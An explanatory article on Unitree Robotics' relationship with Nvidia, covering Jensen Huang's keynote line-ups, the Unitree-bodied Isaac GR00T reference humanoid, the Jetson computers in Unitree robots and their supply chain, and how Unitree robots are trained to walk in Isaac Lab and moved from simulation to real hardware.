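# Unitree Robotics and Nvidia: Jetson computers, Isaac simulation and Jensen Huang's keynotes

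## Unitree, Nvidia and the robots in Jensen Huang's keynotes

Unitree Robotics, based in Hangzhou, China, makes legged robots. Nvidia, an American company, makes the chips used to train most of the world's large AI models. Research versions of Unitree's robots carry Nvidia's small Jetson computers, and engineers train many of the robots' movements in Nvidia's Isaac simulators. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has shown Unitree humanoids in his keynotes since March 2024, and in June 2026 he announced a research robot with a Unitree body and an Nvidia computer.

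### The two companies

Unitree was founded in 2016 and became known for quadrupeds, four-legged robots roughly the size of a dog, before it turned to humanoids. It sold 33,294 quadrupeds and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*, which draws on the company's prospectus. More than 5,500 humanoids shipped in 2025 alone, so Unitree has only recently begun selling them in volume. Revenue rose from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 393 million in 2024 and 1.70 billion in 2025, when customers outside China supplied about 44% of main-business revenue. On 10 August 2026 Unitree opened subscriptions for a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. It offered a tenth of its enlarged share capital at 150.80 yuan a share to raise about 6.1 billion yuan (roughly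 $890 million), valuing the company at about 61 billion yuan.

Nvidia supplies the computers and software that other firms use to build robots, but it does not sell finished robots itself. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, finds the same pattern in its data-centre business. Jetson is a family of low-power computers for robots and other devices, with the processor and graphics chip on one module. Most of the software is called Isaac. It includes Isaac Sim, which computes a robot's physics and what its sensors would see, and Isaac Lab, an open-source framework for training robots in simulation. Isaac GR00T adds AI models, data tools and workflows for humanoids. Robots are still a small business for Nvidia compared with data centres, which dominate its accounts. Miami Herald's *Nvidia just hit a jackpot in the Chinese market* compares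 the robotics strategy to CUDA, the Nvidia programming software that AI developers adopted years before the market was large and then found hard to leave.

### Three computers and a policy

Huang describes the robotics business as three computers. Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of his March 2026 keynote lists one for training, one for simulation and synthetic data, and one "that sits inside the robot itself". The first two are normally in a data centre, and the third is usually a Jetson. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, for example, trains its AI models in the cloud with Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, then runs models for perception and control on an Nvidia chip aboard its robot Digit, according to Oitzman's *Biggest robotics news from NVIDIA GTC day 2* (2025).

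The data centre produces a policy, the trained program that runs on the robot and turns sensor readings, such as the angle of each joint and the tilt of the torso, into motor commands many times a second. Engineers can produce a policy through reinforcement learning, in which they define a reward rather than program the walking movements themselves. The reward is a number that rises, for example, when the robot moves forward at the requested speed and drops when it falls over. The training software repeatedly runs the policy, adds up the reward, and adjusts the policy towards whatever earned more.

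Simulation is attractive mainly because a physical robot would break long before it had fallen often enough to learn this way. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) explains that Isaac Lab can train thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Running the finished policy on a physical machine is called sim-to-real transfer. How well it works depends on how closely the simulated physics matches reality. For example, a policy trained on a simulated floor with too much grip may slip on a real one.

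A walking policy only keeps the robot upright and moving in the direction given as input. That input can come from another program or from a person with a remote control.

### From picture to product, 2024 to 2026

A Unitree robot is confirmed to have appeared in three of Huang's keynotes between March 2024 and June 2026, in the first two as a picture.

The earliest of these keynotes was on 18 March 2024 in San Jose, at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. Huang launched Project GR00T, an AI model meant to work across many makers' humanoids, and finished with a row of life-size images of humanoids behind him, according to *NVIDIA announces new robotics products at GTC 2024* (Oitzman, 2024). Nvidia showed robots from nine makers: 1X, Agility, Apptronik, Boston Dynamics, Figure, Fourier, Sanctuary AI, Unitree and XPENG. The robots that joined Huang in person were a couple of *Star Wars* droids,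 which he said had trained in Isaac (Fortune, 2024). In Nvidia's announcement, Huang called foundation models for humanoids "one of the most exciting problems to solve in AI today".

Unitree (2024) identified its own robot as the H1, which is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 47 kilograms. The company wrote that the H1 "was unveiled at the conference", although it also credited the robot with an earlier speed record of 3.3 metres a second. Unitree said that its own algorithm, running on Nvidia's simulation platform, had let the H1 learn to run, climb stairs, carry 30 kilograms and dance.

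Three months later, Huang spoke in Taipei ahead of Computex, the city's computer trade fair. Fox Business' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang promises new computing age led by Taiwanese tech* (2024) reports that he said, "In the future, Taiwan will build computers that walk," while showing images of nine humanoids. There were also nine makers in March, so the H1 may well have appeared again, but nothing confirms this.

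The evidence is much better for CES, the Las Vegas electronics show, in January 2025. *CES 2025* (Fan and Chen, 2025) lists all fourteen humanoids in Huang's line-up. Six were Chinese: Unitree's H1, XPeng's Iron, Galbot's G1 (unrelated to Unitree's robot of the same name), Robotera's Star 1, Agibot's A2 and Fourier's GR-2. Four came from the American companies Boston Dynamics, Agility, Figure and Apptronik, and the other four from 1X, Mentee, Neura and Sanctuary AI. South Korean media were alarmed that none was Korean.

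Accounts differ on whether the robots were physically present that evening. Fortune (2025) described Huang on stage "surrounded by autonomous robots", while Fan and Chen write that the fourteen were "displayed on the screen". Fan and Chen's account is more specific and fits what Nvidia had done the year before, so Nvidia most likely showed only a picture of the H1 again. Huang said that night that "the ChatGPT moment for general robotics is just around the corner", as Nvidia (2025) also recorded.

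For more than a year afterward, the robots on stage with Huang belonged to other companies. At GTC in March 2025, a small Disney droid called BDX joined him to promote Newton, a physics engine that Nvidia was developing with Disney Research and Google DeepMind. Oitzman's report from the arena doesn't mention a Unitree robot. There is also no confirmation that one appeared at Computex in May 2025, where Huang's main theme was AI as infrastructure. At CES in January 2026, two tiny hopping robots joined him, and Nvidia named Boston Dynamics and Franka among the robotics partners whose work he highlighted.

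GTC on 16 March 2026 was the largest robot showcase of the series. Huang counted "110 robots here" and said he could not think of a robot maker that was not working with Nvidia. A robot of Olaf, the snowman from Disney's *Frozen*, shared the stage with Huang, who told it that it had a Jetson "in your tummy". In the robotics part of the keynote, neither Huang nor the film's narration mentions Unitree, though they name Skild AI, Humanoid, Hexagon Robotics, Foxconn and several others. A transcript records only speech, so a Unitree robot could have appeared on screen without being named. Unitree is also not among the companies listed at the top of that day's robotics announcement (Nvidia, 2026), where its Chinese rival Agibot does appear.

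Unitree had the leading part in Huang's keynote on 1 June 2026 at GTC Taipei, which Nvidia held alongside Computex. Huang presented a humanoid with a Unitree body. "It stands six feet tall and weighs 150 pounds — just like me," he said, as quoted in China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026). It is unclear whether the robot itself was in the hall. The Miami Herald article describes it as "standing behind him" without saying whether this was hardware or an image, and Nvidia's own account of the keynote doesn't settle the question. The show closed with an animated film of robots wandering through Taipei's night markets.

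### The Isaac GR00T Reference Humanoid Robot

The product Huang announced is a reference design, a published and tested combination of parts and software that others can buy or build on. The body is Unitree's H2 Plus, and the hands are the five-fingered Wave model with touch sensing from Sharpa, a Singapore company. The computer is a Jetson Thor, the generation that Nvidia aims at humanoids, and the software is Isaac GR00T. Nvidia (2026) calls it the first open humanoid reference design built on Jetson Thor and GR00T, a narrower claim than some headlines made. Unitree uses the name H2 Plus for the whole product, which the headline of its announcement describes as a humanoid reference robot based on Isaac GR00T (Unitree, 2026).

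The body has 31 degrees of freedom (joints that can move independently) and each hand has 22, for a total of 75. Huang said on stage that each hand has 25, and several news reports repeated it, but that would bring the total to 81. The total in Nvidia's written specification is 75, so 22 is the figure to use.

Each arm can carry 7 kilograms in normal use and 15 at peak. A stereo camera in the head covers 140 degrees horizontally, and wrist cameras film the hands. The battery lasts about three hours, and the remote control has an emergency stop.

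Huang said Nvidia built the robot "for higher education and university researchers" because building one themselves would be "insanely hard to do". Without such a robot, a laboratory that wants to study how a humanoid handles objects must first find a body, fit hands and a computer to it, and make software from several suppliers work together. In Nvidia's announcement, Steve Cousins of the Stanford Robotics Center said that groups with the same robot can also compare and exchange the behaviours they train. Nvidia says researchers keep control of their robot data, training data and logs.

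Four institutions have said they will use it: Stanford's centre, ETH Zurich, the research institute Ai2, and the Advanced Robotics and Controls Laboratory at the University of California San Diego. Nvidia's research arm will use it too. Nvidia also promised to publish a GR00T workflow for Unitree's G1, for groups that already own that robot.

Unitree is the seller, and the planned date is "late 2026". No delivery to a laboratory has been confirmed. Rojas, writing on 5 December 2026, describes the June unveiling and mentions no delivery, but Nvidia's planned window still had some weeks left, so the omission does not indicate a delay. Nvidia's announcement includes the usual warning that many of its products come on a "when-and-if-available basis".

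### What the stage is evidence of

A place in one of Huang's line-ups is fair evidence that a robot maker uses Nvidia's products, since the line-ups are meant to show them off. It is weak evidence of a close relationship, because Nvidia includes so many makers. It chose nine in March 2024 and fourteen in January 2025, and by March 2026 Huang was claiming nearly the whole industry. The reference robot is a stronger tie, since Nvidia picked one body and put its own name on the finished robot. eWeek's *Nvidia, Unitree, and Sharpa Launch New Humanoid Robot for Physical AI Research* presents it as a sign that Nvidia wants to supply reference hardware along with the chips and software.

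None of this amounts to an investment. Nvidia's June announcement covers parts, software and a sales channel, and doesn't mention a stake in Unitree. People suspect a financial motive because the Shanghai exchange's listing committee approved Unitree's share offering on the day Huang spoke. The Miami Herald article calls the timing "not coincidental" but offers no evidence that anyone arranged it, and Nvidia had its own reason to make announcements in Computex week. Huang's endorsement is unlikely to have hurt the offering, but nobody can say how much it helped, because investors were already putting a lot of money into Chinese robotics.

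Critics in China also objected to the partnership, arguing that it would leak Chinese technology and data abroad and so endanger national security, according to TechNews' *與輝達合造人型機器人，宇樹科技在中國陷入質疑* (2026). *Balancing robot brawn with robot brains* (闫, 2026), in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, treated the partnership as a "wake-up call" for the technology industry.

On 21 October 2026, at GTC Berlin, Nvidia added a second reference humanoid alongside Unitree's, the Agile ONE SN from Agile Robots of Munich. Agile Robots (2026) advertised that Huang had presented it live. The specifications in 凤凰网's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026) show that it is smaller and lifts less than Unitree's robot, but it has the same Nvidia computer and software platform.

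| | Reference robot with Unitree body | Agile ONE SN |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Taipei, 1 June 2026 | Berlin, 21 October 2026 |
| Height and weight | nearly 1.8 m, 68 kg | 1.4 m, 40 kg |
| Joints in the body | 31 | 31 |
| Hands | Sharpa Wave, 22 joints each | Wuji Hand 2, 20 joints each |
| Load per arm | 7 kg (15 kg at peak) | 3 kg |
| Onboard computer | Jetson Thor | Jetson Thor |
| Planned sale | late 2026 | early 2027 |

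Nvidia said that Stanford and ETH Zurich, both on the list for the Unitree-based robot, were also interested in this one. European laboratories that would rather not buy a Chinese robot body will soon have an alternative that runs the same Nvidia software.

The keynotes are weakest as evidence of what the robots can do by themselves. A picture of an H1 doesn't show any autonomy. The skills Unitree listed in 2024 were all physical movements, and a robot can run or dance well while a person decides when and where it does so. The reference robot's joint counts and payloads describe the hardware available to a control policy, but universities are supposed to develop the policies. Huang also places the breakthrough in the future. In January 2025 he said the "ChatGPT moment" was just around the corner, and at the time of the Berlin event 21 months later he said it was "fast approaching".

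Counted trials are a better guide than keynote appearances. In November 2026 Nvidia released GR00T 2, a model that learns to handle objects from demonstrations. Docca reports an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. These are strong results for the model, but someone will have to repeat the trials on an H2 Plus.

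## Jetson computers inside Unitree's robots

The G1 EDU, the research version of Unitree's 1.3-metre humanoid, has two onboard computers. One runs Unitree's software for balance and walking, and buyers cannot log in to it. The other, a Jetson Orin NX, runs the buyer's programs. The basic G1 has no Jetson but can still walk, so Nvidia's hardware matters mainly to people who want to program the robot.

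### From sensors to motors

Each joint of a G1 has two encoders, which measure its angle. The control computer reads the encoders along with the tilt of the torso, and Unitree's walking program uses these numbers to choose a target for every joint. A driver board at each motor then works out the torque, or turning force. In the interface that Unitree offers to programmers, a command to one joint contains five numbers: a target angle, a target speed, an extra torque, a stiffness and a damping value. The driver combines them with the measured angle and speed:

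torque = extra torque + stiffness × (target angle − angle) + damping × (target speed − speed)

If the stiffness is 100 newton-metres per radian and the knee is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target, the stiffness term contributes 10 newton-metres of torque. The knee of a G1 EDU can produce at most 120 newton-metres, according to Kang Wei's *G1* (2025), a technical guide from the robot supplier Weston Robot. The damping term slows the joint as it approaches the target so that it doesn't overshoot.

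The G1 has an Intel RealSense depth camera and a Livox lidar, which measures distances with a laser. In the EDU version, a program on the Jetson can use both, for example to find a door and steer the robot towards it. The program sends a speed and a turning rate over the robot's internal network to the control computer, which converts them into steps.

A researcher can also switch off Unitree's walking program and send joint commands straight from the Jetson. Laboratories do this to test walking policies they have trained themselves, but the robot may fall if their program crashes. With the simpler speed commands, the control computer keeps the robot balanced whatever happens on the Jetson.

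The control computer's chip is less clear. Kang Wei gives the computer's network address and notes that it is closed to users, but doesn't name the processor. Unofficial developer notes identify it as the RK3588 from the Chinese company Rockchip. That chip fits the "8-core high-performance CPU" in the basic G1's specification, but many other chips also have eight cores. The identification is plausible, but Unitree hasn't confirmed it.

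A walking policy needs so little computing that a modest chip could run it. For example, a typical small neural network might read 100 sensor values, pass them through layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and output targets for 29 joints. It has about 219,000 weights and uses each one once per step, so running it 50 times a second takes about 11 million multiplications a second. An ordinary processor core can do billions. The Jetson is useful for heavier work, such as interpreting camera images or running a large AI model.

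### Which robots have a Jetson

Unitree's May 2026 prospectus lists which versions buyers can program. The list is a good but inexact guide to which versions are likely to contain a Jetson.

| Robot | Version | Can buyers program it? | Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 (quadruped) | Air, Pro | No | No |
| Go2 (quadruped) | EDU | Yes | Orin Nano or Orin NX |
| R1 | Air, basic | No | No |
| R1 | EDU | Yes | Orin, optional |
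| G1 | Basic | No | No |
| G1 | EDU | Yes | Orin NX |
| H1 | All | Yes | Orin NX, optional |
| H2 | Basic | No | Unconfirmed |
| H2 | EDU | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| H2 Plus | Reference robot | Yes | Thor |

The G1 and H2 Plus entries are the most reliable. Configurations of the Go2, R1 and H1 vary by seller and year, so a buyer should check them before ordering. Unitree also sells "high computing power" kits separately, so a robot may not have the computer it left the factory with.

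The H1 is an exception because its standard computers are Intel processors, one for Unitree's software and one for the buyer's, and the Jetson is an extra. A table in Kang Wei's guide lists Hyper-Threading and other Intel features for the G1's Jetson, but an Nvidia chip with Arm cores cannot have them. Those rows probably come from a description of an Intel-based robot, possibly the H1. The table's figures for the Jetson's memory and graphics processor do match Nvidia's specifications.

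Research and education customers most need a Jetson, but there is no confirmed figure for their share of Unitree's humanoid sales. Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 at an average price of 166,400 yuan, while the basic G1 starts at 85,000 yuan and the R1 Air at 29,900. Many buyers must therefore have chosen robots priced well above the basic G1, such as an EDU version or a full-size model. The average doesn't show how many of each were sold, so it supports the idea of a large research market but doesn't measure its size.

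### Orin NX and Thor

The reference robot's Jetson Thor is a much larger computer than the Orin NX in a G1 EDU. Nvidia's ratings for the two modules are:

| | Jetson Orin NX (16 GB) | Jetson Thor T5000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 100 trillion | 2,070 trillion |
| Number format for that figure | INT8 | FP4 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 102 GB per second | 273 GB per second |
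| Power | 10–25 W | 40–130 W |

Nvidia later added a faster mode to the Orin NX, with a higher rating and a higher power limit. The 918-megahertz graphics clock speed that Kang Wei lists is for the original mode.

Thor's figure of 2,070 counts FP4 operations, while the figure of 100 counts INT8 operations, so Thor isn't necessarily 21 times as fast. INT8 stores each number as an 8-bit integer with 256 possible values, and FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format with only 16 codes. A chip can do more FP4 operations in the same time because each one handles fewer bits. FP4 is also less precise, so engineers have to check that a model still works after they round its weights.

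Eight-bit figures allow a fairer comparison. Nvidia rates Thor at about 1,035 trillion operations a second in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, roughly ten times the Orin NX figure. Both ratings assume sparsity, meaning half of a model's weights are zero in a regular pattern and the chip can skip them. The chip runs a model without that pattern at about half the advertised rate.

For large models, memory can matter more than either number. A model with 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 6 GB, and the chip has to read all of it to produce one output. The Orin NX can read 102 GB a second, so it can produce at most 17 outputs a second, compared with about 45 for Thor. On this measure Thor is only 2.7 times as fast. Its greater advantage is that it can hold bigger models. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB at the same precision. Because a Jetson's processor and graphics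 chip share one memory, that leaves only 2 GB of the Orin NX's 16 GB for cameras and everything else.

Few of Unitree's customers received a robot with such a model already installed. Unitree says in its prospectus that it has put a language model on the G1 and some other robots, but that it did not deploy its own general models for robot behaviour at scale between 2023 and 2025. During that period, demand for a powerful onboard computer came largely from people developing their own software.

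### What the computer costs in battery life

The H2 Plus has a 972 watt-hour battery that lasts about three hours, so its motors, sensors and computers together use about 324 watts on average. Thor's power range of 40 to 130 watts would be 12% to 40% of that.

Thor's true share of the power depends on what the robot was doing during those three hours, which is unclear. If Thor was running close to its minimum power, running it at full power would add 90 watts and shorten the battery life to about 2 hours 20 minutes. If it was at its maximum, only 194 watts were left for everything else.

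The G1 EDU has a smaller battery but a much smaller Jetson. Kang Wei lists 13 cells in series and a capacity of 9 ampere-hours. At a typical 3.6 volts per cell, the battery stores about 421 watt-hours, so a two-hour running time implies an average power draw of about 211 watts. The Orin NX's 10 to 25 watts would be 5% to 12% of that draw.

Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, has been openly sceptical of putting powerful chips in humanoids. At a Qualcomm summit in September 2025, he said that a graphics card such as Nvidia's 4090 would empty a robot's battery within minutes and produce unmanageable heat and noise, according to Caixin's *Unitree CEO Flags Heat, Power and Wiring as Robot Hurdles* (2025). The 4090 is a desktop card that can draw 450 watts. Adding that to a G1's usual load would empty the battery in a little under 40 minutes, so Wang slightly exaggerated, but few researchers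 would want a robot with such a short running time.

Thor uses less than a third as much power, so the remark was not a rejection of Jetson. According to an AI-generated digest on Caixin's page, Wang also said that a robot's computer should ideally draw less than 100 watts at peak, and that chips like those in mobile phones are promising. The digest is weaker evidence than the article, and phone chips were a natural subject at a Qualcomm event. If it is accurate, Thor at full power exceeds Wang's preferred limit. Nine months later, Unitree and Nvidia announced a robot with a Thor computer. Laboratories may accept the higher power use more readily than other buyers, because they can recharge between experiments and often want to test models too large for a smaller computer.

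### Where the modules come from

Unitree doesn't say in the prospectus how much it spends on Nvidia products. It says it buys imported materials through agents in China, and that these made up about 20% of its raw-material purchases from 2023 to 2025. It warns that tighter US trade restrictions and export controls could hurt these purchases and its technical cooperation.

Unitree bought 794 million yuan of raw materials in 2025. If imports kept their 20% share that year, they were worth about 159 million yuan, or $23 million. Jetsons can be only part of this sum, which also includes other imported components.

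Kharon, an American firm that researches sanctions and supply-chain risks, inferred that Unitree buys Nvidia Jetsons from Beijing Plink AI Technology. In an earlier version of its prospectus, Unitree named Plink as a supplier of "certain international-brand" modules and development boards. Kharon looked at Plink's online listings for such products and found only one international brand, Nvidia's Jetson.

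The inference is reasonable. The G1 EDU contains a Jetson, which must come from some supplier, and Kharon also cites a 2025 announcement in which Nvidia named Unitree as an early adopter of Thor. But neither fact shows that Plink supplies all of Unitree's Jetsons, or that it supplies only Jetsons.

In the May 2026 version, Unitree replaced several suppliers' names with letters, and Plink's name does not appear in the lists of its five largest suppliers. Of the top five in 2025, three sold mainly mechanical parts, one was Shanghai Yaoli Electronic Technology, and one, "Supplier D", sold 30.0 million yuan of electrical materials. Plink must be either Supplier D or a smaller supplier, so Unitree bought at most about 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) of materials from it that year, or 3.8% of the total. Unitree may also have bought Jetsons from other suppliers, so its total spending on them could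 be higher.

Unitree's largest anonymous purchase was a 33.9 million yuan contract, signed in November 2025, for electronic components from "Supplier Z". Nothing in the contract list indicates that Unitree was stockpiling Jetsons. Memory chips are at least as plausible, since Unitree reports that their price rose sharply soon afterwards.

Unitree's connection to Intel is easier to quantify. Yaoli supplied Unitree with 37.3 million yuan of components in 2025, more than Plink could have supplied. According to the earlier filing, Yaoli sells Unitree cameras and core boards as the distributor of an unnamed international brand. Kharon identifies that brand as Intel because Yaoli distributes Intel's RealSense cameras and small NUC computers. The G1's RealSense camera is consistent with this identification. Another supplier, Weikeng, sells American and European components, including the electronic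 switches that control power to a robot's motors.

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, told Kharon that 20% understates Unitree's dependence on foreign technology. He found critical parts from Japan and Germany that Unitree doesn't disclose. He also objects to counting by country of origin, since a part made in China may depend on foreign machines and technology. Unitree's percentage measures what it spends on imports, not how hard they would be to replace, and the lack of even a cheap module can stop production of the robot that needs it.

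Unitree says it keeps several supply channels for each type of material. This protects its supply of standard parts such as screws and battery cells. A second distributor of Jetsons helps if the first runs out of stock, but not if Nvidia stops supplying both or US rules forbid the sale.

### Replacing the Jetson

Unitree could keep selling basic G1s without Jetsons, because the control computer already handles walking. EDU versions would need a different computer to run buyers' programs, and the difficulty of switching would depend on what those programs do.

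Several chips have ratings close to the Orin NX's. By 2025 Qualcomm sold a robotics processor rated at about 100 trillion operations a second, and D-Robotics, a Chinese company that grew out of the car-chip maker Horizon Robotics, had a development board rated at 128 trillion. The RK3588 is far behind, with an AI accelerator rated at 6 trillion. These are makers' peak figures, which don't show how fast a particular robot program would run. Thor is harder to match, especially for laboratories that need its 128 GB of memory.

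Among the alternatives, Intel has the clearest precedent because Unitree already sells the H1 with Intel processors. These run ordinary robotics software and small policies well, but a standard Intel laptop processor is much slower than a Jetson at running large neural networks. Intel and Qualcomm are also American companies, so switching to either would do little to protect Unitree from US export rules.

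Software is the larger obstacle. Many robotics programs use Nvidia's CUDA, directly or through libraries built on it. A small walking policy is easy to move to another chip because engineers can export it to a neutral file format such as ONNX and run it on almost any processor. A large vision model takes more work. Engineers have to convert it with the new chip's tools, rewrite any operations those tools don't support, and often round the weights to a different number format. They then have to retest it on the robot, because a correct answer that comes too late can still make the robot drop an object. Programs that use Nvidia's robotics packages need replacements for those too.

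Most of this would fall on Unitree's customers. A laboratory may have years of code written for a Jetson, and much of the published code it borrows from other groups is also written for one. Unitree could offer a cheaper or faster module and still lose sales if that code no longer ran.

An external computer avoids some of these problems. The G1 EDU has two gigabit Ethernet ports and a 24-volt outlet that supplies up to 5 amperes (120 watts). A researcher could mount a small computer on the robot's back and power it from the robot's battery, or connect the robot to a desktop with an Nvidia card. A desktop would allow far larger models without reducing battery life, but the robot would depend on a cable or wireless link. A backpack adds weight and wiring. At the Qualcomm summit, Wang named failure-prone cables as another hardware problem that chipmakers overlook.

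Unitree has made no confirmed switch away from Jetson in its research robots, and with the H2 Plus it has moved to a newer Jetson generation. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker whose humanoids also featured in Huang's line-ups, instead runs its Iron humanoid on three of its own Turing chips, which it rates at a combined 2,250 trillion operations a second. XPeng also uses the Turing chip in its cars, so it can spread the design cost over far more machines than the 5,215 humanoids Unitree sold in 2025.

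## Training Unitree robots in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab

Unitree publishes code for training its robots' movements, much of it built on Nvidia's Isaac software. It also publishes a version built on MuJoCo, an open-source physics simulator from Google DeepMind, so customers don't have to use Isaac. Avoiding Nvidia's chips is harder, because the MuJoCo training code also requires them.

### Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab

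Nvidia no longer supports Isaac Gym, the 2021 predecessor to Isaac Lab, but many published robot policies came from it. Most earlier simulators calculated physics on a computer's main processor, then copied the results to the graphics chip that ran the neural network. Isaac Gym did both jobs on the graphics chip, which cut training for complex tasks from days to hours, according to *Isaac Lab* (Mittal, Roth and colleagues, 2025).

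Isaac Sim is the simulator, with a physics engine called PhysX and a separate renderer for camera images. A person can use it without training anything, for example to check whether a robot fits between two shelves.

Isaac Lab is a training framework that Nvidia originally built on top of Isaac Sim. Engineers use it to define which measurements the policy receives, what earns a reward, when an attempt ends and how the physics varies between attempts. It also includes models of motors and sensors, which research groups previously rewrote for each project. In 2025 Nvidia planned to add the Newton physics engine.

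### Teaching a G1 to walk

Unitree's main Isaac Lab repository, unitree_rl_lab, supports the Go2 quadruped, the H1 and the 29-joint version of the G1. The older unitree_rl_gym is a similar repository for Isaac Gym.

Training starts with a model of the robot, a file that lists the shape and mass of each body part and the limits of each joint. Isaac Lab loads this file and simulates copies of the robot, typically 4,096, on one graphics chip. The copies cannot touch each other, and each gets its own command, such as walking forward at 1 metre a second.

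About 50 times per simulated second, the policy receives each copy's joint angles and speeds, rate of rotation, direction of gravity, previous action and command. It outputs 29 target joint angles for each copy. A simulated motor controller converts these to torques with the same kind of formula that the real G1's driver boards use. PhysX then simulates the robot's motion in several smaller time steps, commonly four of 5 milliseconds each. Isaac Lab calculates the reward, checks which copies have fallen and resets those to a standing position.

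The reward for walking is the sum of many terms. One common term for speed is exp(−error²/0.25), with the error in metres per second. A robot that should walk at 1 metre per second but manages 0.8 earns 0.85 for that step, and one that stands still earns 0.02. Other terms subtract points for jerky commands or joints at their limits. Without them, the policy might reach the right speed with a violent shuffle that would damage a real robot.

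After some simulated walking, often 24 steps per copy, the program has 98,304 examples and updates the policy. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an action more likely if the action led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. It also limits the size of each update, because examples collected with the old policy are less reliable for improving a very different one. A second neural network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. Engineers discard the critic after training, so it can use exact information from the simulator, such as the robot's true speed.

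The number of simulated copies matters more than how fast each one runs. In an hour at real-time speed, 4,096 copies gather as much experience as a single physical G1 would in about 171 days of continuous walking.

### The training objective

The policy that engineers are looking for has the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over many versions of the physics:

J(θ) = E_φ E_τ [ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T ]

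- θ is the set of weights in the policy's neural network, which training adjusts.
- J(θ) is the score of a policy with those weights.
- φ is one version of the physics, such as a particular floor friction and torso mass. E_φ is the average over the range of versions that the engineer chose.
- τ is one attempt by the robot. E_τ is the average over attempts with the same physics, which differ because of sensor noise and because the policy tries slightly random actions during training.
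- r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and T is the last step.
- γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61% as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away about 8%. Training therefore pushes the policy strongly to avoid a fall in the next second or two, but only weakly to plan a route across a building.

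Because J is an average, a policy can score well even if the robot falls on an unusual floor. If the engineer trains it on a very wide range of floors, the policy with the best average may take short, careful steps that are safe on all of them but slow on a good floor.

### Leaving the simulator

Once the score stops improving, the engineer exports the policy to a file that runs without Isaac and tests it in a second simulator. Unitree's instructions use MuJoCo. The control program used in that test can also run the policy on a physical G1, after the engineer switches off Unitree's built-in walking program.

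Running a policy in a second simulator is an easy way to check whether it depends on a quirk of the first. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated G1 in Isaac Gym to copy human movements. For the hardest group of movements, the average error in the position of its body parts was 116 millimetres in Isaac Gym. When they ran policies trained there in other simulators, the error rose to 148 millimetres in Isaac Sim, which Nvidia also makes, and 175 in Genesis, another open-source simulator.

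Real hardware also differs from the simulation in other ways. A motor's friction changes with wear and temperature, and commands take time to reach it. If a knee turns at 5 radians a second, a delay of 20 milliseconds puts it 0.1 radians from its last measured position. At the earlier example's stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, that changes the torque by 10 newton-metres. Contact is also hard to simulate, because a small error in when or where a foot lands changes the force on the whole leg.

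Isaac Lab can model some of this directly, using motor models that can include delays, friction that is higher at rest than in motion, and torque limits that depend on speed. Engineers can also train a small neural network on measurements from a real motor and use it as the simulated motor.

Researchers use domain randomisation for properties they can't measure well, giving the simulated robots different physics. Nvidia's *SONIC* project varied the friction between a G1 and the ground from 0.3 (slippery) to 1.6 (very grippy). It also moved the centre of mass by up to 10 centimetres and simulated pushes that changed the robot's speed by up to half a metre a second. A policy that stays upright under these conditions has a better chance of doing so on a real floor whose exact friction is unknown.

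Randomisation covers only the properties that developers think to vary. The G1's ankles, for example, have a mechanical linkage that ordinary simulation models represent poorly, and varying the floor friction does not correct that.

### Experiments on physical G1s

Mittal and colleagues list the G1 and H1 among the robots with ready-made walking tasks in Isaac Lab, but they name only ANYmal and Boston Dynamics' Spot as robots on which trained policies transferred robustly to hardware. The best evidence of such transfer for the G1 comes from separate projects.

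*ASAP*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia, aimed to correct the simulator with data from the real robot. The team first trained policies in Isaac Gym to copy movements from videos, such as kicks and jumps. They ran five movements 30 times each on a physical G1 and recorded its motion. They then replayed recorded commands in simulation and trained a second network to adjust the commands until the simulated robot moved like the real one. If the real motors were weaker than the simulated ones, for example, this network would learn to weaken the leg commands. Finally, they retrained the original policies in the corrected simulator and ran them on the robot without the second network.

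The average position error fell from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick. For a celebration copied from the basketball player LeBron James, which was not in the correction data, it fell from 159 to 112 millimetres. These are useful gains, but the comparison covers only two movements and doesn't show how often the robot fell.

Collecting the data also overheated motors and broke two G1s. Correcting all 23 joints used in the experiment would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. A laboratory with one G1 might reasonably accept the larger error instead.

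Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) instead put far more computing into the simulation in *SONIC*. Their team at Nvidia trained one policy to follow 611 hours of recorded human movement, adapted to the G1's body. They ran Isaac Lab on 128 graphics chips for seven days, with 4,096 simulated copies of the robot on each chip. The largest policy has 42 million weights, about 190 times as many as the walking network described earlier, but runs in 1 to 2 milliseconds on the robot's Jetson.

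Their settings imply that each copy gathered about 6 hours and 40 minutes of experience during the week, so it ran about 25 times slower than real time. But the 524,288 copies together gathered roughly 400 years.

The policy completed all 124 movements in simulation and 123 of them on the physical G1, with one attempt at each on the robot. The average error was 26 millimetres on the robot and 22 in simulation. For the feet, it was 54 and 29, which is consistent with contact being hard to simulate. This is strong evidence that the policy transfers to the robot for the kinds of movement in the data. The result doesn't extend to stair climbing or sitting, which the team had removed from the training data because the G1 could not do them in the simulated setting.

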